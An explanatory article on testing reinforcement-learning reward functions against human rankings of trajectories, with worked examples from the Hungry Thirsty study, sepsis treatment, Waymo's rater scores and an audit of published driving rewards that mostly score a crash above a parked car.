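# Checking a designed reward against human demonstrations and expert practice

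## What it means for a reward to agree with people

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training AI systems, such as robots, game-playing programs, self-driving cars and language models, by scoring what they do. After the system acts, code called the reward function turns what happened into a number, and a learning algorithm adjusts the system to increase the total of future numbers. Most practical tasks, such as driving, don't come with a score, so somebody has to write the reward function. If they get it wrong, a stronger learning algorithm doesn't help, because it only gets better at maximizing the wrong score. One way to catch the mistake early is to score some behaviour that people agree is good and some that they agree is bad, and check whether the good behaviour scores higher.

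A few terms make that procedure exact. At each step of a task the system is in some situation (a *state*), takes an action and lands in a new state. The *reward function* maps those three things to one number. A *policy* is the rule by which the system picks its actions. It usually gives each action a probability, so the same policy can behave differently on two runs. A *trajectory*, written τ, is the complete record of one run, states and actions from start to end, and a trajectory that a person produced by doing the task is a *demonstration*. The *return* of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards:

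G(τ) = r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + … + r_T

Here r₁ is the reward at the first step and T is the number of steps. Designers often include a *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, by which each later step counts for less:

G(τ) = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 1 the two formulas are the same. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average of G(τ) over the runs the policy would produce. Control engineers minimise a "cost" and economists maximise a "utility", but the structure is the same. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2022) set out eight sanity checks for reward functions in *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* and note that the checks also apply to cost functions.

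Suppose a car has three steps to drive. The reward function gives +1 for a step that brings the car closer to its destination, 0 for a step it spends standing still and −1 for a crash.

| Drive | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrives | +1 | +1 | +1 | +3 |
| Crashes at the third step | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Stays parked | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Because the returns are numbers, they rank arriving first, crashing second and staying parked last. Any reward function ranks any set of trajectories, including those its designer never thought about. Nobody coded a preference for crashing over staying parked; it follows from adding up the rewards. Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, include a slightly longer drive, with four steps of progress and then a crash, that has a return of +3, compared with 0 for the parked car.

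Whether a bigger crash penalty corrects the ranking depends on the discount factor, γ. With a penalty of −3 and no discounting, the crashed drive returns 1 + 1 − 3 = −1, which puts it below the parked car. With γ = 0.5, the penalty is multiplied by 0.25 because the crash comes last. The drive then returns 1 + 0.5 − 0.75 = 0.75 and ranks above the parked car again. This is why Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, treat the reward function and the discount factor as a pair that ranks trajectories. They also compare only trajectories that begin in the same state, because otherwise the comparison would mix up what the system did with where it started.

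The arithmetic is simple, but people who design rewards often skip it. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) gave 30 practitioners an hour with a toy task called Hungry Thirsty. An agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another, and its score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it is not hungry. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and thirst comes back at random. Participants chose four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not, and 83% of them talked about how good each condition was on its own. One gave 1.0 for neither hungry nor thirsty, −1.0 for both, and 0.3 for hungry but not thirsty, which looks like fair credit for being halfway there. Under those rewards, the best policy is to stay at the water and drink indefinitely, because the agent keeps earning 0.3 there and a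 trip to the food risks the −1.0.

Only 47% of the participants submitted a reward that still encoded the task when food and water were in opposite corners. Most participants were graduate students and some were undergraduates, so this figure doesn't estimate how often professional teams fail. However, a four-number reward on a tiny grid is among the easiest to design.

Nearly all of them (97%) also used reward shaping, although every available algorithm could learn the task without it. Reward shaping is extra reward that a designer adds to guide learning, such as a bonus for keeping to the middle of the lane. It is separate from the reward for the desired outcome, such as arriving safely, but both count toward the same total, so unless the designer is careful, shaping can change which trajectory scores higher.

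### The preference-ordering test

If a reward function ranks trajectories and people rank them too, somebody can lay the two rankings side by side. Knox and colleagues write the comparison as a formula. For two trajectories A and B,

A ≺ B ⇔ G(A) < G(B)

where A ≺ B means that people like A less than B. In words: people prefer B to A exactly when the return of A is below the return of B. Taken literally, the formula also demands a tie in return wherever people are indifferent, so the useful pairs are the ones on which people are not indifferent at all. "People" may be one person, or a process that settles matters among many, such as the one that issues regulations. The stock example is the crash against the parked car, which came out the wrong way round in seven of the nine published driving rewards that Knox and colleagues could test.

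Treating a task as an ordering of trajectories is respectable theory as well as a convenient test. Abel, Dabney and colleagues, in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, count it among three ways of saying what a task is, and prove that reward functions can express many such tasks. (Many is weaker than all.)

The formula must hold for every pair, so one clear counterexample, such as a crash that outscores a parked car, is enough to refute it. How much damage the reversal does depends on the learner. Arriving still has the highest return in the table, so a learner good enough to arrive every time would do what people want, and the reversed pair would never come up. A learner that cannot yet arrive can only crash or park, and training pushes it towards the crash.

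The gap between the two returns does not measure how severe a reversal is, because multiplying every reward by ten makes the gap ten times larger without changing any ranking. The strength of people's preference is a better guide. Knox and colleagues consider a reversal severe when people strongly prefer one of the two trajectories. Severity is separate from how much of the remaining order is right, which Muslimani and colleagues measure with the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, a score from −1 to 1.

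Passing a check proves much less about a reward than failing one. In the Hungry Thirsty study, 83% of participants wrote rewards that worked when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but many of those rewards failed when the two were in opposite corners.

The test asks people to rank trajectories rather than score them. Knox and colleagues justify this by arguing that people struggle to score trajectories consistently, while saying which of two is better is sometimes easy. To score a slow, clean drive and a quick one that scratched a door, for example, someone needs an exchange rate between minutes and scratches, and they need to hold it steady over hundreds of drives.

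The evidence that people agree more when comparing items than when rating them is decent but mixed. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings, with five experts assigned to each of three categories. The experts judged the paintings once on a scale from 1 to 5 and once by picking the better of two. Kendall's W, a measure of agreement that reaches 1 when all judges produce the same ranking, was 0.795 for the comparisons and 0.697 for the ratings. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) tested both methods on translations in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*. Their raters found comparing slightly easier than rating (5.69 against 4.8 on a ten-point scale of ease), but agreement was about equally low with both methods. After the researchers corrected for each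 rater's tendency to score high or low, agreement was somewhat higher for the ratings than for the comparisons.

Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, cite a study in which people found ratings less effort than comparisons. They also point out that someone comparing two bad behaviours can prefer one or call them equal, but cannot say that both are bad.

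None of this weakens the test much. Kreutzer and colleagues' raters had trouble comparing translations that were similar or similarly bad, but a tester can choose pairs that differ clearly, such as a crash and a parked car. Coarse ratings are also enough, since a trajectory that people call "good" ought to have a higher return than one they call "bad".

### Checking a reward and learning one

Human comparisons are better known for their use in reward learning, where an algorithm fits a reward function to demonstrations, comparisons or ratings instead of an engineer writing one by hand. Checking can use the same kind of data, but it tests whether the returns from a finished reward function, wherever it came from, fall in the right order. It doesn't change the function.

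At best, a learned reward has passed the check only on the pairs in its own data. Fluri, Lang and Abate (2024), in *The Perils Of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, describe learned rewards that have low error on their data but lead to a policy with large regret, meaning it falls far short of the best available policy. This happens mainly because training moves the policy's behaviour away from the situations the data covered. They also prove that a sufficiently low error rules out large regret, but this helps only someone who knows that their own error is low enough.

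*Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) applied tools for interpreting neural networks to learned rewards and found that the rewards sometimes implement surprising algorithms. It recommends checking whether a learned reward fails to reflect human preferences before training anything on it.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, properly separate learning a reward from checking it. Their method learns from comparisons between imagined outcomes, such as few critical cases under a long, strict lockdown versus more cases under looser rules. The lockdown simulation never runs during learning. To check the learned reward, they then compare its ranking of 500 trajectories from the task's actual environment, none used in learning, with the correct ranking. The correct ranking comes from a true reward, which is known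 in the experiment. Outside an experiment no such reward exists, so people have to supply the ranking.

### Checking before training and watching afterwards

Most designers train a system on the reward and watch how it behaves. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) calls this the rollout method, where a rollout is one run of the trained policy. If the behaviour looks wrong, the designer edits the reward and trains again. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners and found that 92% had arrived at their latest reward by trial and error.

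Training on each candidate reward takes a lot of computation. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which compares programs that automate the loop, gives an example budget of five rounds of ten candidate rewards with a million training steps each, or fifty million steps to produce one reward function. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that runs on a physical robot or in a slow simulator can be risky as well as costly. Checking a reward on a pair of trajectories only requires adding up the reward along each one, and a person can write out both trajectories by hand.

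The larger problem is that the judgement of a reward depends on the learner used to test it. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 reward functions for Hungry Thirsty and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did at the real task. Then they changed the learning rate, which sets how far each experience moves the agent's estimates, and ranked the rewards again. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.11, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Changing the algorithm had a similar effect. With the same reward function, an algorithm called DDQN reached a cumulative score of 232,055 and one called A2C reached 107. A designer would have kept that reward after testing it with DDQN but rejected it after testing it with A2C, and neither test would have shown whether the reward ranks behaviour as people do.

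Booth and colleagues looked at the 22 practitioners in the study who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts. Fifteen of them had chosen a reward that did clearly worse, under at least one standard algorithm, than another they had already tried.

Good behaviour after training is also weaker evidence of a good reward than it seems. Many reward functions lead to the same good run in a given environment, and *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* warns that only a small subset of them match what the user wants. The three-step driving reward would look fine as long as the trained car happened to arrive. That paper proposes EPIC, a distance between reward functions that avoids training but requires someone to supply a trusted reward to measure from. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* objects that people turn to reward learning precisely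 when they cannot write such a reward down. The preference-ordering test needs only people's judgement of the pair.

Watching the trained behaviour is still useful, because a tester can only check behaviour that somebody has thought of. For *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two of the researchers watched simulated humanoid robots that had trained to walk or crawl. Nine of 67 policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and they judged all nine unnatural. A scripted robot that hopped while facing backwards scored about as well. Hardly anyone would have thought to test for backwards hopping in advance, but once someone has seen it, it makes a good test case when paired with an ordinary walk.

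## Choosing the behaviours to compare and the people who rank them

A preference-ordering test needs some trajectories and somebody to rank them, and both choices limit what the test can find. If the only bad behaviour in the test set is a crash, a reward that favours tailgating will pass. If the judge ranks the trajectories wrongly, the designer may change a reward that was fine.

### What to put in the test set

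A useful test set mixes good, bad and middling attempts with no attempt at all, because each can expose a different mistake.

| Behaviour | Example in driving | Mistake it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Competent demonstration | A careful driver's ordinary commute | Penalties that good driving keeps setting off |
| Plain failure | A drive that ends in a crash | Credit for progress that outweighs the failure |
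| Doing nothing | A car that stays parked | A bad attempt that scores above no attempt, or a good one that scores below it |
| Mediocre attempt | A late arrival with harsh braking at every junction | Wrong trade-offs, or no term for quality at all |

Doing nothing is on the list because the system can nearly always do it. In driving it is also safe, which is why Knox and colleagues can use a parked car as the better behaviour in their test pair. But withholding all treatment from a patient in shock is one of the worst trajectories available. Mediocre attempts matter because a half-trained system produces many of them.

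Recordings of people at work are the obvious source of competent behaviour, but they contain few examples of anything else. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how the self-driving company Waymo searched 6,391,012 miles of driving logs for rare and difficult situations. Software picked out 6,888 miles, about 0.1%, and human reviewers kept roughly 30% of that. A random sample would have been almost entirely uneventful driving, which can't test how a reward scores driving in an emergency.

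Partly trained agents provide behaviours in the middle of the range. For the Hungry Thirsty grid task, Muslimani and colleagues stopped agents early in training and grouped their runs by how many steps the agent spent not hungry (fewer than 30, 30 to 59, and 60 or more), then drew four runs from each group. The best possible policy averages about 96 such steps, so the top group included runs well short of it.

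A tester can script failures that nobody has recorded. A tester can also take a faulty recorded trajectory and change as little as possible to remove the fault, which Knox and colleagues recommend for confirming a suspected loophole. The two versions then differ in one respect, so a wrong ranking can be traced to that difference. Adding random noise to a demonstrator's actions and replaying them in a simulator takes even less work. More noise usually makes the behaviour worse, but someone should check the results, since a slightly noisy drive may be as good as the original.

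The tester also has to choose situations. He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, automate part of this choice. Their method assumes that the designer's reward works in the situations the designer had in mind, and it keeps track of other rewards that would have worked there too. It then proposes the situation in which the designer's next answer should rule out the most of these rewards. In a simplified task where a car merges into the leftmost lane, the proposed situations tended to be edge cases where the current reward failed. The method needs a simulator or a model of the environment to generate these situations.

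### Why bad behaviour is worth collecting

Failures are the hardest part of the set to get. In the position paper *Position*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) argue that robotics is short of them because each one takes robot time and may break something, and because dataset builders filter out unsuccessful runs. They blame this shortage for a flaw in current reward models for robots, which are neural networks that score a video of a robot step by step.

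Tian and colleagues tested three such models with what is effectively the preference-ordering test. The videos and human scores came from RoboArena, a benchmark in which evaluators at several sites run robot policies without knowing which is which and score each run, for example 0 for failure and 100 for success. They used 723 tasks with two to six runs each. For every pair of runs with different human scores, they checked whether the run that the evaluator scored higher also had the higher total reward.

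The three models ordered 72% to 77% of the pairs correctly for picking up and placing objects. Accuracy fell to the low or middle 60s for turning objects to a new position and for pouring, and to 52% to 62% for tool use, such as wiping a whiteboard. Guessing would give 50%. There were only 47 tool-use tasks and 30 pouring tasks, against 427 for pick-and-place, so the exact figures for those two categories are less certain than the downward trend.

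In one failed run, the researchers' own robot was instructed to lift a lid with two hands and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The robot lifted the lid but hit the bowl on the way to the table. All three models gave high rewards throughout, because the run looked like progress.

A common check for such models would miss this. It measures whether the predicted values rise over the course of expert videos. A model that tracks only progress can do very well on this check, because the test set contains only successes and no failures that the model should score lower.

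Tian and colleagues then showed one of the models, GVL, some examples of failure before it scored new runs. GVL prompts a general-purpose model, here GPT-5, so it needed no retraining. Written descriptions of failures barely helped. Adding videos of real failures raised accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks, and adding step-by-step rewards for a failed run raised it by about 10% even on pouring and tool use. The examples came from the same tasks GVL then scored, so the gain could well be smaller on a task with no recorded failures.

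A camera doesn't record force or touch, so one objection is that the models lack information. But according to the paper, people judge these runs accurately without those signals. That seems right for a lid hitting a bowl, though less so for a grip that is about to slip.

These were learned rewards, so the accuracy figures don't carry over to rewards that engineers write by hand, though the advice about test sets does. Telling a completed task from a missed grasp is easy for people and fairly easy for a reward. More informative pairs are obvious to people but differ little in what the reward measures, such as two lids that both reach the table, one of them by way of the bowl. Adding noise is a poor way to make such pairs. One of the three models, ReWiND, had learned from failures made by altering successful recordings. Tian and colleagues object that these examples don't resemble real failures,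 in which a robot's first mistake changes what it sees and does next.

### How many trajectories are enough

Ranking trajectories takes people's time, so it would help to know how few are enough. Muslimani and colleagues measured this for the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC), their score for how well a reward's ranking agrees with a person's. They computed the TAC of 54 Hungry Thirsty reward functions on 1,200 trajectories and again on a small subset, then measured how similarly the two sets of scores ordered the reward functions. They did this 50 times for each subset size.

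| Trajectories in the subset | Average correlation with the 1,200 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.795 | 0.131 |
| 12 | 0.828 | 0.105 |
| 25 | 0.930 | 0.036 |
| 100 | 0.979 | 0.009 |
| 500 | 0.992 | 0.005 |

Sets of 12 trajectories did surprisingly well on average, but results varied enough that an unlucky set could do noticeably worse. Increasing the number to 25 closed more than half of the remaining gap.

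A dozen may not be enough for a larger task. Hungry Thirsty is a four-by-four grid. With the food and water in place, the agent can be in only 64 situations (16 squares, hungry or not, thirsty or not). The reward is four numbers, and a single run of 200 steps can test all of them. A driving reward might include a penalty for passing too close to cyclists, and no number of trajectories without a cyclist would test it. Muslimani and colleagues also used the task's own score in place of an expert, so their rankings contained none of the mistakes a person would make.

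The correlation also shows only that a small set can roughly sort 54 rewards from better to worse, not that it would catch one rare, serious fault in one reward, which is what a safety tester would ask about. For a large task, it is probably safer to count situations than trajectories, and to make sure that every term in the reward changes the return in at least one pair.

### Who does the ranking

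For some pairs of behaviours, it hardly matters who ranks them. Knox and colleagues assumed, without polling anyone, that any appropriate set of stakeholders would agree about the crash and the parked car. But their list of stakeholders in a self-driving car includes passengers, taxi companies, manufacturers, regulators, cyclists, pedestrians and people who live along the road, and the weight each deserves may differ by region. A passenger in a hurry and a parent on the pavement will agree about crashes but may disagree about speed on a residential street.

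A regulator's rule is attractive because somebody has already settled the argument between those groups in public, but such rules cover little. Knox and colleagues look at the measures California uses for self-driving cars, such as miles driven per "disengagement" (when the autonomous mode switches off or the safety driver takes over). Each measure counts distance and one kind of bad event. Improving one measure can even worsen another, since a safety driver who takes over early lowers the miles per disengagement but may raise the miles per collision. Such a rule helps rank a pair in which one car crashes, but not a pair in which one car brakes harshly and the other arrives late.

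Muslimani and colleagues envisage a single domain expert, who knows the task but not reinforcement learning, working with an engineer who knows reinforcement learning but not the task. Consulting one expert is quick, and the expert can make fine distinctions that rules leave out. However, the result can be no better than that person's judgement, and Muslimani and colleagues warn that their score can mislead if the stated preferences don't reflect what the expert really believes. They leave the use of several experts to future work.

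The easiest option is to use no judge and assume that whatever the demonstrator did was better than the alternatives. Each log can then yield any number of pairs. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from recorded behaviour, traditionally relies on much the same assumption, that the behaviour is close to optimal.

### When the demonstration is not the better behaviour

Demonstrators make mistakes. If a driver drifts out of the lane while reaching for a coffee, a reward that ranks a steadier drive above that demonstration is correct. Such mistakes are easy to spot on replay, and a tester can delete them.

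Habit is harder to notice because everyone shares it. If all the drivers in a city creep over the stop line, creeping will look like skill in the logs, and comparing those drivers with each other will not show that it is only a habit.

Sometimes the demonstrator is right but acts on information that the reward doesn't receive. Xu and colleagues give the example of a flock of birds on the road, which is hard to handle for driving scores that rely on the labelled positions of other road users. They also point out that leaving the road a little can be reasonable in an emergency, although such scores penalise it heavily. A driver who swerves around an unlabelled obstacle will therefore score below one who drives on. The tester should keep such a pair, because it exposes an input that the reward lacks.

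The demonstrator and the designer may also want different things. A courier with a deadline accepts jolts that a designer of robotaxis would not, so the courier's logs accurately record a preference the designer doesn't share. The designer can often find this out by asking drivers what they were trying to do.

### Sepsis: expert practice as evidence

Even skilled doctors can disagree about the best treatment, as they do for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. In its most severe form, septic shock, blood pressure falls dangerously low, and doctors give intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. They usually start with norepinephrine and may add a second drug, vasopressin. They still disagree about how much to give and when.

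In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to hospital records of these decisions, which they described as mostly suboptimal. *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (2025), which reuses their code, has a simple reward of +100 at the end if the patient survives, −100 if not, and 0 at every earlier step. The 2018 system recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors had given, according to *Learning dynamic treatment strategies for coronary heart diseases by artificial intelligence*. In a separate group of patients, Komorowski and colleagues found the lowest mortality where the doctors' doses happened to match the system's.

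Some of the difference may be habit. *A Reinforcement Learning Model for Optimal Treatment Strategies in Intensive Care* found that clinicians gave no vasopressor about 85% of the time and attributed this to the standard practice of giving several litres of fluid first. According to *Severity-stratified vasopressor-escalation strategies in septic shock*, the guideline threshold for adding vasopressin, a norepinephrine dose of 0.25 to 0.5 micrograms per kilogram per minute, also comes from expert practice and not from randomised trials. A tester who judged the reward by doctors' timing would be checking it against a convention.

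A later paper, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), concentrated on that second drug, using the records of 14,453 patients from 232 hospitals. According to Lesnick's summary, its learned rule would have started vasopressin in more patients than doctors did (87% against 31%) and at a lower dose of norepinephrine (0.20 against 0.37). Patients whose treatment agreed with the rule had lower odds of dying in hospital (adjusted odds ratio 0.81).

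The study does not establish that the rule beats the doctors, because it was retrospective and patients whose treatment matched the rule may have differed in ways that the adjustment missed. *ABC's of AI* urges caution because the benefit is larger than randomised trials of vasopressin-type drugs would suggest. In those trials, the relative risk of death was 0.95 (range 0.87 to 1.04). The gap is smaller than it looks, because an odds ratio of 0.81 corresponds to a relative risk of about 0.88 if 40% of patients die. Natalie Achamallah, a critical-care physician quoted in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, also says the study does not show that reinforcement learning is better than clinicians at these decisions.

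Clinicians' practice is evidence about good treatment, and fairly strong evidence against a reward that favours something no clinician would do. But treatment could be better than current practice, so a sepsis reward isn't wrong just because it ranks giving a vasopressor earlier above the usual timing.

One way to avoid the problem is to have clinicians judge how a patient fared, without assuming that the doses were right. For *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) had three clinicians grade 150 discharge summaries from 1 to 5. Grades 1 and 2 were for patients who died, and grades 3 to 5 were for survivors with progressively better recoveries. The clinicians agreed closely, with a weighted kappa of 0.917, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Part of that agreement is unsurprising,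 because the summaries showed whether the patient lived and weighted kappa counts near misses as partial agreement.

The grades show why mediocre cases belong in a test set. Without discounting, the ±100 reward gives every survivor the same return, so it cannot rank a full recovery above survival with severe complications. Pairs of one survivor and one death would not reveal this problem. The grades also depend on how ill patients were at the start as well as on their treatment, so a fair comparison needs patients who were about equally ill. Any two trajectories in the test likewise need a common starting situation.

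### Several rated answers to one scene: Waymo's Rater Feedback Score

Driving scenes also often have more than one good response. A car behind a stopped bus can wait or go round it. If the logged car waited, a test that treats the log as the preferred behaviour will count going round as an error.

Xu and colleagues deal with this by having trained raters score three trajectories for each scene. The raters first find the moment when the driver has to make a decision. A prediction model then generates up to 64 five-second continuations, and software sorts them by speed, acceleration and lane changes. The raters choose three from a shortlist of usually fewer than 12. At least one must show good driving, with a score of 6 or more, and the other two should do something different and may be worse.

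Raters start each trajectory at 10 points. They deduct 2 for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficiency, and can deduct more when several faults occur together. They see only what the other road users did in the original recording, so they cannot see how a cyclist would have reacted to a different manoeuvre.

The Rater Feedback Score then grades a new trajectory by its distance from these three, measured 3 and 5 seconds ahead. Around each rated trajectory is a rectangle that counts as close enough. At higher speeds it allows 1 metre to the side and 4 metres along the road at 3 seconds, and 1.8 and 7.2 metres at 5 seconds. At walking pace these limits are half as large. For a rated trajectory with score s, the new trajectory earns

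s × 0.1^max(d − 1, 0)

where d is the distance divided by the limit, sideways or lengthwise, whichever ratio is larger. Inside the rectangle d is at most 1 and the new trajectory earns the full s. At each of the two times the calculation keeps the best result from the three rated trajectories. It then averages the two and raises anything below 4 to 4.

Suppose a fast-moving car follows a trajectory with a score of 10 but is 1.2 metres to one side of it at 3 seconds. Then d is 1.2, and the car scores 10 × 0.1^0.2, or about 6.3. If it is back inside the rectangle at 5 seconds, it scores 10 then, and its final score is about 8.2.

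Across 19 systems entered in Waymo's public challenge, closeness to the logged drive was only mildly related to the rater score. WayNet was among the closest to the logs but had one of the lower rater scores. HMVLM ranked near the top on rater score, although it was further from the logs than many other entries. Copying the demonstration is evidently a different skill from driving in a way that experts approve of, at least in rare situations.

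The raters' original scores are more useful for checking a reward than the formula. Because the formula has a minimum of 4, a trajectory matching one the raters gave a 2 gets the same result as a trajectory unlike any they saw. The formula therefore can't rank poor trajectories against each other, as the original scores can. The three trajectories scored from each starting moment give up to three ordered pairs, and Waymo has released the scores for 479 scenes, which gives at most 1,437 pairs. In DriveCritic, another driving dataset, people compare two trajectories directly.

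### When the judges disagree

Judges will disagree about some pairs, and a majority vote is a poor way to settle them because it can produce a cycle. Suppose three judges rank a cautious, a brisk and an average drive. The first prefers cautious to brisk to average, the second brisk to average to cautious, and the third average to cautious to brisk. By two votes to one, cautious beats brisk, brisk beats average, and average beats cautious. A reward function gives each drive a numerical return, and numbers can't be ranked in a cycle, so every possible reward function would fail the test because of the voting method.

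A safer rule is to test only the pairs on which the judges clearly agree and record the rest as ties. Unanimous pairs cannot form a loop as long as each judge is consistent. Where judges give scores instead of comparisons, the tester can require a minimum gap between scores. Tan and colleagues, for example, build pairs only from patients whose grades differ by a set amount. On Waymo's scale, a one-point gap can be a single case of unnecessary braking, so two points or more would be a sensible minimum. The tester should fix the threshold before computing any returns, to avoid the temptation to choose one that excludes the pairs the reward got wrong.

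A tie recorded this way means that a reward may rank the pair either way without failing, not that people are indifferent. A record of who disagreed is useful, because if the passengers all chose one drive and the cyclists all chose the other, somebody has to decide whose preference the reward should follow. Knox and colleagues suggest that driving may ideally need several reward functions for different groups and places, or one that takes the context as an input.

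A drawback of this rule is that the pairs everyone agrees on tend to be the easy ones. If only crashes and parked cars are left, the tester should look for more pairs like the lid and the bowl, which people agree on easily but the reward might still rank wrongly.

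## Computing returns: a crash against a parked car in nine driving rewards

Once a tester has two behaviours and knows which one people prefer, they only need to compute the return each earns under the reward and compare the two. Knox and colleagues did this for published driving rewards. Unlike most of the Hungry Thirsty participants, the researchers who designed these rewards were specialists publishing in respected conferences and journals, yet most of their rewards gave a crash a higher return than a parked car.

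### How the audit worked

Knox and colleagues published the audit as a preprint in 2021 and in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2023. They gathered 19 papers on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving, including all 13 they had found in the top robotics and machine-learning venues and six from venues that focus on driving. By their own account, they chose ten of the 19 arbitrarily for close study. For each of the ten, they tried to find everything that affects a return: the reward function, the discount factor, the length of a time step and the conditions that end a run.

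Only one of the ten papers stated all of this. For the other nine, Knox and colleagues had to write to the authors, and some details were still missing afterward. For a highway-driving paper, the first author did not know how much simulated time passed in one step.

The calculation covers nine of the ten rewards because a collision appears to be impossible in the tenth reward's task. Knox and colleagues did not calculate returns for the nine papers outside the close study, but after reading those papers' rewards, they expected a similar proportion to fail.

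Knox and colleagues compared two hypothetical cases, one in which a car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and one in which it stays where it was last parked. They calculated the return for each from the length of the route, the speed of the car and the length of a time step. Where they had to guess, they favoured the driver by assuming that the car incurred no needless penalties before the crash and generally collected as much of each positive reward as the paper's own results or good driving would allow. When they could not tell how long the route was, they assumed 1 km. They did not discount rewards, in line with the usual view of how to specify a task with a definite end, although nearly all the papers discounted during training.

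Seven of the nine rewards gave the crashed drive the higher return. The two that passed, one for driving through crowds and one for crossing intersections, still allow far more crashes than human drivers have.

### The CARLA reward, line by line

One of the seven comes from *CARLA*, in which Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017) introduced an open-source simulator of town driving that much of this research uses. They trained a car in it by reinforcement learning, alongside two other kinds of driving system. Their reward has five terms, each of which rewards or penalizes a change since the previous step. The table applies it to the two test drives and to a completed one, under the audit's assumptions that the route is 1 km long, the speed is 60 km/h and the crashing car ends up entirely in the opposite lane.

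| Term | Weight | Crash halfway | Parked | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress towards the goal | +1 per metre | +500 | 0 | +1,000 |
| Change in speed | +0.05 per km/h | +3 | 0 | +3 |
| Change in collision damage | −0.00002 per unit | −0.00002 | 0 | 0 |
| Change in overlap with the pavement | −2 for the whole car | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Change in overlap with the opposite lane | −2 for the whole car | −2 | 0 | 0 |
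| **Return** | | **501** | **0** | **1,003** |

The drive that crashes scores 501 points more than the parked car. The collision subtracts 0.00002 points, the same amount the car gains by moving a fiftieth of a millimetre. The penalty for leaving the lane is 100,000 times as large as the collision penalty.

That tiny figure depends on how the simulator measures damage. Knox and colleagues treat damage as a fraction from 0 to 1, so a total wreck counts as 1. However, *Measurements*, a page of CARLA's documentation, describes a running total of the force of each impact, in kilogram-metres per second. A 1,500 kg car that hits a wall at 60 km/h and stops dead would add about 25,000 units, for a penalty of 0.5 points. The documentation postdates the reward, because it uses the metric standard units that CARLA adopted in *release 0.8.0* (2018). If the 2017 version counted in centimetres instead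 of metres, the penalty would be about 50 points, and the crash would still have a far higher return.

Dosovitskiy and colleagues suggest that their trained car hit few pedestrians because such collisions brought a large negative reward, but the formula makes that unlikely. It uses the same coefficient for all collisions, and a pedestrian is much lighter than a car, so in the documented units, knocking one down at 60 km/h would reduce the reward by less than 0.03 points.

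Because each term measures a change, its contributions also cancel over a run. A car that drives onto the pavement loses 2 points and gets them back when it returns to the road. Without discounting, a car that drives 400 metres along the pavement and then rejoins the road has the same return as one that never left it. A tester who compared these two runs would find another fault, one that does not involve a crash.

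### The other six failures

The remaining six rewards came from different groups and different tasks, though several used the CARLA simulator.

Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka (2019) trained a car to get through a roundabout. Every tenth of a second, it receives a reward equal to its speed in metres per second, up to a maximum at 5 m/s, minus 0.1 for the time taken. Jaritz and colleagues (2018) rewarded speed along the track in a racing game. *CIRL* (2018), which combines imitation of human drivers with reinforcement learning, gives the car a reward equal to its speed in km/h every tenth of a second. Min, Kim and Huh (2019) set a highway task in which the car receives up to 1 point per frame for speed and half a point for each vehicle it overtakes.

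Wang and colleagues (2020) reward the car for keeping its distance from other vehicles and penalize it for missing a target speed. *End-to-End Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Implicit Affordances* (2019), by Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, gives the car up to 1 point per step for matching a desired speed that depends on traffic lights and obstacles.

The returns below are from the audit. The last column converts each collision penalty into the amount of good driving that earns it back.

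| Reward | Crash halfway | Parked | Completed | Collision penalty | Time to earn it back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen: roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 | 10 | 0.2 s |
| Jaritz: racing game | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 | none | – |
| *CIRL*: town | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 | 100 | 0.2 s |
| Min: highway | 673.9 | 0 | 1,368 | 10 | 0.3 s |
| Wang: town | 174.8 | −3,711.2 | 549.6 | 50 | 6.7 s |
| Toromanoff: town | 599 | 25 | 1,200 | 1 | 0.1 s |

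(For Min's completed drive the audit prints 1,357.9, but its own terms add up to about 1,368. The order is the same either way.)

The last column shows that most of these rewards give the car points at every step, ten or more times a second, but penalize a collision only once. In *CIRL*, the speed reward is 60 per step and the collision penalty is 100. At ten steps a second, the car earns 18,000 points in half a minute of driving. Its total is still large after losing 100 points for the crash and another 1,000 that the audit subtracts for a second in the opposite lane.

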